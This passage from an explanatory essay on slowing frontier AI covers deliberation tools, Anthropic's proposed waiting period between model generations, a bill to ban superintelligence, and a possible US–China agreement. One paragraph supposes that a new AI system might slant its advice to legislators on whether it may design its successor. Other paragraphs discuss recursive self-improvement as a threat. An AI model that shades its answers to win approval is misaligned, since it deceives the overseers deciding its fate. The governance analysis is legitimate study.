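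Each group member first wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members ranked the drafts predicted to do best and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write a revised statement, and the members voted again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, a modest lead, and the mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals. Members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. Results were similar with a representative sample of about 200 people. But the system did not check facts, so if everyone in a group wrongly believed that a rival was six weeks behind, the statement could repeat the mistake and win unanimous approval.

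In a larger trial in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents proposed some 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them over about a month. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit grouped and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. The participants chose to take part, so they may not have been typical. Planning for local growth also involves no secrets or deadlines. In a paper from early 2026, several of the Habermas Machine's designers argue that such tools could ease the usual conflict between including many people and letting them deliberate carefully, but that important technical and practical problems remain.

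Tools that help Congress check what agencies say might be more useful to it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches. Committee staff could use one to compare the project's reports with its computer logs and find research steps that a person had approved without reading. The tool could also draft hearing questions overnight, which would help members who had only two weeks.

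But officials may have better AI than legislators. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. If that gap held while progress ran ten times faster, a committee relying on open models would be behind the project by more than three years of progress at today's pace. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild the technical staff it lost in 1995. Those staff would need the project's newest systems as well as training, so the law would have to give the committee access to those systems on the same day the project's own researchers get it.

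Even then, the committee might be asking the new system whether it should be allowed to design its successor. A system whose goals favored approval could slant its answer, and staff might not notice. Staff could ask older systems from several companies the same question and look for disagreements. None of this would do much to shorten the time people need to make up their minds.

### A waiting period for new models

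People inside the AI industry called for a slowdown throughout 2026. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro urged a temporary slowdown of frontier AI, and an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that safety work was falling behind. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that he thought an extra year or two would be especially valuable for improving safety techniques and tests.

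In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Full recursive self-improvement means a model building its successor without human involvement. He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

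The speed limit is a waiting period between training a new model and using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of an article hostile to the plan. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with safety research exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he said the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

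The wait would limit how many generations of models a company could produce in a year. The table assumes that building each model takes no time, so it shows the fastest pace the rule would allow. The last column applies the wait to the August case, in which Congress returns after five weeks.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | Total wait over six generations | What happens in the August case |
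|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks | It ends three weeks before Congress returns |
| 60 days | 6 | About a year | Congress has 25 days left to act |
| 90 days | 4 | About a year and a half | Congress has 55 days left to act |

This rule would directly address the most extreme scenarios, because a legal minimum time between generations would rule out the runaway growth that Ord analysed. However, it would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. The previous model could also keep doing research during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop. And a company might avoid the wait by improving an existing model in many small steps and counting none of them as a new model.

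The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop instead of slowing down a little. He supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach a dangerous level. The table's twelve weeks come from that assumption, and they seem short for solving problems that researchers have worked on for years.

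Twelve weeks would be more useful to Congress, but only if its members knew the wait had started. Anthropic's wait is meant to let its own staff study the new model. A law could require the developer to notify a joint committee on the first day and share test results as they came in. A 90-day wait would give the committee time for closed hearings and a short citizens' panel, and Congress could still pass an emergency statute before the wait ended.

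The obvious difficulty with waiting is that rivals could catch up. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers did not slow down too, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead, and four could use up a year's lead. They might slow down somewhat anyway, because some of them learn by copying American models and would have less to copy. In the August case, the rival is only six weeks behind, so even a 60-day wait would be longer than the lead.

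Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one competitor had not slowed its releases. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", and for a company in a close race they probably are. But Anthropic alone decides whether the delay has achieved its purpose, and could end it without asking anyone.

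Some critics doubt that the companies mean it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the June proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" from a company that was about to sell shares. A six-week delay does cost something, so this criticism is weaker now than it was in June, but it is still fair when applied to the larger slowdowns, which the companies say they would accept if others did too.

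### Pausing until a new department is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would slow development much more. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would cover AI systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

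The bill would keep superintelligence illegal after the pause, defining it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and reckless violations of some provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, according to the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

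The bill sets no length for the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could build the department. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, took a year to open and three years to get a Senate-confirmed director. A pause of one to three years seems a reasonable guess. The president, who nominates the department's leaders, could end the pause by rushing out weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Congress would then need to pass a new law to change the outcome.

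The compute threshold is also a weak point. Using the 4.5-month doubling time for software that Chan and colleagues start from, a model that needs 10^25 operations to train today would need about a sixth as many a year later. The department could adjust the threshold every year, but only once it had been set up. Meanwhile, researchers could keep testing new methods on smaller models, which the pause does not cover, and apply what they had learned to larger models once it ended. The pause would then give Congress time but end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The permanent ban would remain, though regulators might struggle to tell in advance which training run would break it.

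The pause would apply only in the United States, so foreign developers could continue. A pause of more than a year could use up the whole lead that Amodei describes. People who consider superintelligence likely to be fatal would still prefer a pause, because they would lose nothing by falling behind in a race to disaster, but those who fear a Chinese lead more would not. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, but Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda when the new Congress meets.

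### An agreement with China

A deal with the main rival would remove much of the pressure to hurry. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to check each other's compliance. *AI 2040* recommends this course, called Plan A, and describes the outcome as plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview on the plan, stress that economic growth would still be very fast.

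Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that Plan A assumes the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce, advanced chips, which inspectors can find and count. Under the plan, many companies and countries would get close to the frontier, so no government could gain much by suddenly diverting a large cluster of chips to a secret project. Ten extra years would leave time for several elections, ordinary bills and many citizens' panels, but also for governments to change their minds and leave the deal.

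In an online discussion of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, one critic argued that controls on data centres would fail if researchers discovered a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons research. One commenter pointed out that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. Another warned that limits on publication would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

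That exchange matters for democratic control because Plan A relies on openness. If AI research had to be public, legislators and voters could follow it, and secret preparation like that before the August decision would be illegal. Restricting publication might slow AI more, but it would leave the knowledge with a few officials and researchers in each country. The extra time would be much less useful to people who did not know what was happening.

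Other proposals vary in ambition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that might delay superintelligence for decades. It also proposes reaching the treaty in stages, since governments are unlikely to sign it right away. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would start with the existing US–China dialogue on AI and have the two governments write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would not slow AI development by itself, but it could shorten later negotiations, when a month would matter more.

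Secret cheating is the main danger for any of these deals. Satellites and inspectors can look for signs of chips and power use, but better software leaves none. A government that suspected cheating might restart its own project or attack the other side's data centres. Chan and colleagues want countries to decide in advance whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research, and to share information about incidents. If a president waited until August to begin, he would have only an intelligence estimate to go on, and the rival would have little reason to trust him.

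### Who controls the brake

Any power to slow AI research is also a power over the companies that do it. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one it favours, and the June order against Anthropic makes that warning more plausible.

Amodei's proposal would be open to the same abuse. If American companies are only a few months apart, an agency could move one from first place to last by extending its wait from 90 days to 180, without accusing it of wrongdoing. The agency could justify the decision with secret test results, and by the time a court had examined them, the company's rivals would be a generation ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. He also thinks the largest companies would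 shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. His own company might well be subject to those rules, but his point about officials is still valid.

Limits like those in the draft law on automated research would reduce the danger. Any extension would cover every developer with a system of similar ability and would lapse after a month unless Congress approved it. A joint committee would see the agency's reasons within days, so a company that suspected favouritism could at least complain to people who had seen the evidence.

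These limits would be hardest to enforce on a government-controlled project. The President would control both the agency that ran the waiting period and the project that had to wait. He could extend the wait for private companies and find reasons to shorten it for his own project, and only his own staff would be able to show that he had shortened it.
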